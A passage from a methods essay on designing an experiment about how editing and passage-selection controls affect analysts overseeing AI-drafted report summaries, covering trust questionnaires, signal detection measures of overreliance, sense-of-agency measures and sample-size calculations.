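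For this experiment, it is safer to assign each analyst to only one oversight arrangement. After collecting the main results, the researchers could ask every analyst to try the other arrangements on an extra report and say which gave them the most control. This would show the analysts' preferences without affecting the main results.

### Time on task

Analysts with more controls will probably take longer, as people who could edit headlines did. If analysts who can edit catch more errors, the extra time may be the reason, and they might have caught as many by just reading the summary for longer.

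Adjusting the results statistically for time is a poor solution because editing causes some of the extra time, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. A strict time limit would create a different problem, because people with more controls would have less time for each. Time limits may also help explain why the laboratory and field results for blog posts differed.

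A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a generous time limit and record how long each person spends on the passages and on the summary. The researchers can then report the errors people catch per summary and per hour. The version of selection in which people's choices don't affect the result also helps, because they still spend time reading and choosing passages.

People can spend the same time on a task in two conditions but do different amounts of work. The image editors used the same software with and without an AI feature that proposed adjustments and starting values. They spent about 17 minutes on an image either way, but made 26 adjustments per minute with the feature and 11 without it. Yet they felt less in control with the feature (p = 0.046), and some did not understand why the AI had proposed particular adjustments. This result is tentative because the study had 12 participants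 and many measures, but it is a good reason not to use the number of edits as a measure of control.

### Measuring trust and perceived accuracy

Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire divides trust in automation into five parts: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. The three statements that Honeycutt and colleagues adapted from it correspond to the first three parts.

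A study of oversight should report each part of its trust questionnaire separately, because control may affect the parts differently. Suppose choosing passages helps an analyst understand the system but also shows her how much it misses. Her understandability rating might rise from 4 to 5 while her reliability rating falls from 4 to 3. The average would stay at 4, hiding both changes. The questionnaire should also specify whether "the system" means the AI model alone or the whole arrangement, including her corrections. A separate question should ask whether she would use the system for her next report.

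The researchers can measure the error in perceived accuracy by subtracting the measured accuracy from the analyst's estimate, separately for the system's drafts and for the reports she submits. If she estimates that the drafts are 70 per cent accurate and they are 80 per cent accurate, her error is −10 points. If she estimates 95 per cent for final reports that are 90 per cent accurate, her error is +5 points.

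The researchers should also report the average size of these errors, ignoring their sign. If half the analysts are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low, the signed errors average zero even though nobody is well calibrated.

Asking the analysts about all four summaries together is better than asking about one, because people can count the faults in a ten-sentence summary. Honeycutt and colleagues made their rounds too long for counting and asked people to estimate instead. The analysts should also estimate how much of the important material the summaries covered.

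### Catching errors and rejecting too much

Researchers can measure overreliance as the share of false sentences that an analyst leaves in the report unflagged. An analyst who rejects almost everything would score well on this measure alone, so researchers also need to count the true sentences she rejects. Signal detection theory uses both figures to estimate separately how well an analyst tells true sentences from false ones and how readily she rejects sentences in general.

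Let H, the hit rate, be the share of false sentences she rejects, and F, the false-alarm rate, the share of true sentences she rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A higher d' means better discrimination. A c of zero means no tendency to accept or reject, a negative c means a tendency to reject, and a positive c means a tendency to accept.

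| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.25 |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.51 |

Suppose two reviewers each check a report of 100 sentences, 20 of which are false. Reviewer A catches 16 errors and wrongly rejects 16 true sentences, while Reviewer B catches 18 and wrongly rejects 32. B catches more errors because she rejects more sentences overall, but she is slightly worse at telling true sentences from false ones. She is the better choice only if missing an error is more than eight times as bad as rejecting a true sentence.

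Overall accuracy can hide the difference between the ability to detect errors and the tendency to report them. When Chen and colleagues gave the language models a more detailed account of how an answer had supposedly been checked, their average accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent. The models still caught nearly every error, and their sensitivity (d') rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy fell because they flagged more correct answers as wrong. Their response criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58, and false alarms rose from 39 to 60 per cent.

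The same calculation changes how to interpret the table-checking experiment. Based on the group averages, d' was about 2.0 for people with the whole article, 1.9 for those with passages and 1.8 for those with AI explanations. The corresponding values of c were about 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2. The explanations seem to have made people much readier to accept entries, with a smaller effect on how well they distinguished correct entries from incorrect ones. These estimates are rough because they use averages and depend heavily on a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If the true rate were 4 per cent, d' with explanations would be about 1.5.

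An analyst who catches all eight false sentences has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of false sentences, which gives 8.5/9, or 0.94. The researchers should apply the same correction to false alarms, and do so for every analyst.

For chunk selection, H can be the share of relevant passages an analyst includes and F the share of irrelevant ones. People who cannot choose passages have neither score, so researchers should compare all groups by how many of the two planted omissions they notice or repair.

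### Asking about control

The headline experiment included a statement about influence. The analysts need more specific statements, such as "I decided which sources the summary used" and "I could change any sentence I disagreed with". *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six questions inspired by an existing Sense of Agency Scale.

Toida distinguishes three experiences that a single question about control would merge: making the decision oneself, being able to choose otherwise, and being guided by someone else. An analyst who accepts the system's suggested passages might feel both that she made the decision and that the system guided her, and it would be useful for a designer to know both.

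The researchers can compare these answers with her actual influence by counting the sentences that would have been different without her choices and edits.

### Timing an action and its result

Psychologists also measure the sense of control indirectly. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers can ask people to estimate the interval, or to read the time of each event from a fast-moving clock hand. A shorter perceived interval is supposed to reflect a stronger feeling of control.

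In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) varied the level of automation for 13 people in a flight simulator. When another aircraft blocked the route, participants at the lowest level chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to carry it out. At higher levels, the system took over the choice, then the setting, and finally the button press. A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay.

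Participants' estimates of the delay grew longer at each level, and they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. The average within-person correlation between the two measures was −0.84, but this uses only four points per person, and any two measures that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly. At the highest level, people pressed nothing, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound. The other three levels provide better evidence because everyone pressed the same button and the estimates still differed. The levels are also cumulative, so the experiment cannot show whether setting the heading matters to people who have chosen it themselves.

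Later studies cast doubt on whether binding measures what people mean by control. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had 78 people press keys to produce tones. They found clear binding, but its strength was unrelated to how confident people were that they had caused the tones. The task was so simple that most people probably had little doubt, which would leave their ratings little room to vary. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* also found no relationship between binding and scores on a general agency questionnaire (p = 0.41). According to the review *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, researchers have found similar binding when nobody intended an action.

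The most relevant evidence comes from two experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), in which people instructed a computer that then acted for them. Their time estimates suggested a feeling of agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. An analyst who tells a model to add a caveat is in a similar position. If her employer wants to know whether she accepts responsibility for the report, her considered judgement is more relevant than her estimate of a delay.

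Binding is also impractical for this experiment. It requires timing short intervals repeatedly, but a summary may take a minute to produce and each analyst works on only four summaries. Asking analysts directly about their sense of control and measuring their actual influence would be more useful.

### How many people the experiment needs

The size of a difference is often expressed as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. (It is unrelated to d' in signal detection.) To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly this many people in each of two groups:

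n = 2(2.8/d)²

To compare two groups, a study needs about n = 2 × (2.8/d)² people in each, where d is the standardised effect size. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For a medium effect of d = 0.5, n is 2 × 5.6², or about 63. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. If only 60 per cent of analysts use an optional control, an effect of 0.5 among users shrinks to 0.3 overall, and the study needs about 175 people per group.

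The factorial design is efficient because it uses the same 128 analysts to test both editing and selection. To test editing, for example, the researchers compare the 64 analysts who can edit with the 64 who cannot. An interaction between editing and selection is much harder to detect. If selection helps people who can edit by 0.5 more than it helps people who cannot, the researchers need about 500 analysts to find this reliably. If they don't find an interaction with 128, they should treat the question as open.

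Few insurers could spare even 128 analysts. If each person tried two arrangements, and their scores under one correlated at 0.5 with their scores under the other, about 32 people would be enough to detect a medium effect. When professionals are scarce, this is a strong reason to accept that some learning will carry over from one arrangement to the next.

The researchers should also choose one main outcome in advance. If they test eight unrelated measures and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 34 per cent.

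### What a null result can show

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size would probably detect. With ten people per group, that effect is 2.8 × √(2/10), or about 1.25 standard deviations. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, this is a difference of about 1.25 points.

| Experiment and comparison | People per group | Smallest d detected 80% of the time |
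|---|---|---|
| Headlines, any two methods | 10 | 1.25 |
| Text classifier, students, any two kinds of feedback | about 31 | 0.71 |
| Text classifier, online workers, any two kinds of feedback | 48 | 0.57 |
| Checking tables, any two aids | 54 | 0.54 |
| Agent plans, able to edit or not | about 124 | 0.36 |

These figures apply to simple comparisons between two groups and are slightly optimistic for the smallest studies. Even so, the null results deserve different weight, because the headline experiment would have missed a medium effect about four times out of five, while the agent experiment would almost always have detected one.

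Small studies also distort the effects they detect. With ten people per group, a difference is significant only if Cohen's d is at least about 0.9. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it by at least three-quarters.

To claim that an arrangement makes no important difference, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes differences of that size. Suppose the insurer would care about an effect of 0.5 in either direction, and the study finds a difference of zero. With 63 analysts in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.35, so the insurer can reasonably conclude that any effect is too small to matter. With ten in each group, the interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.9, and the insurer still does not know whether control helps, harms or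 makes no difference.
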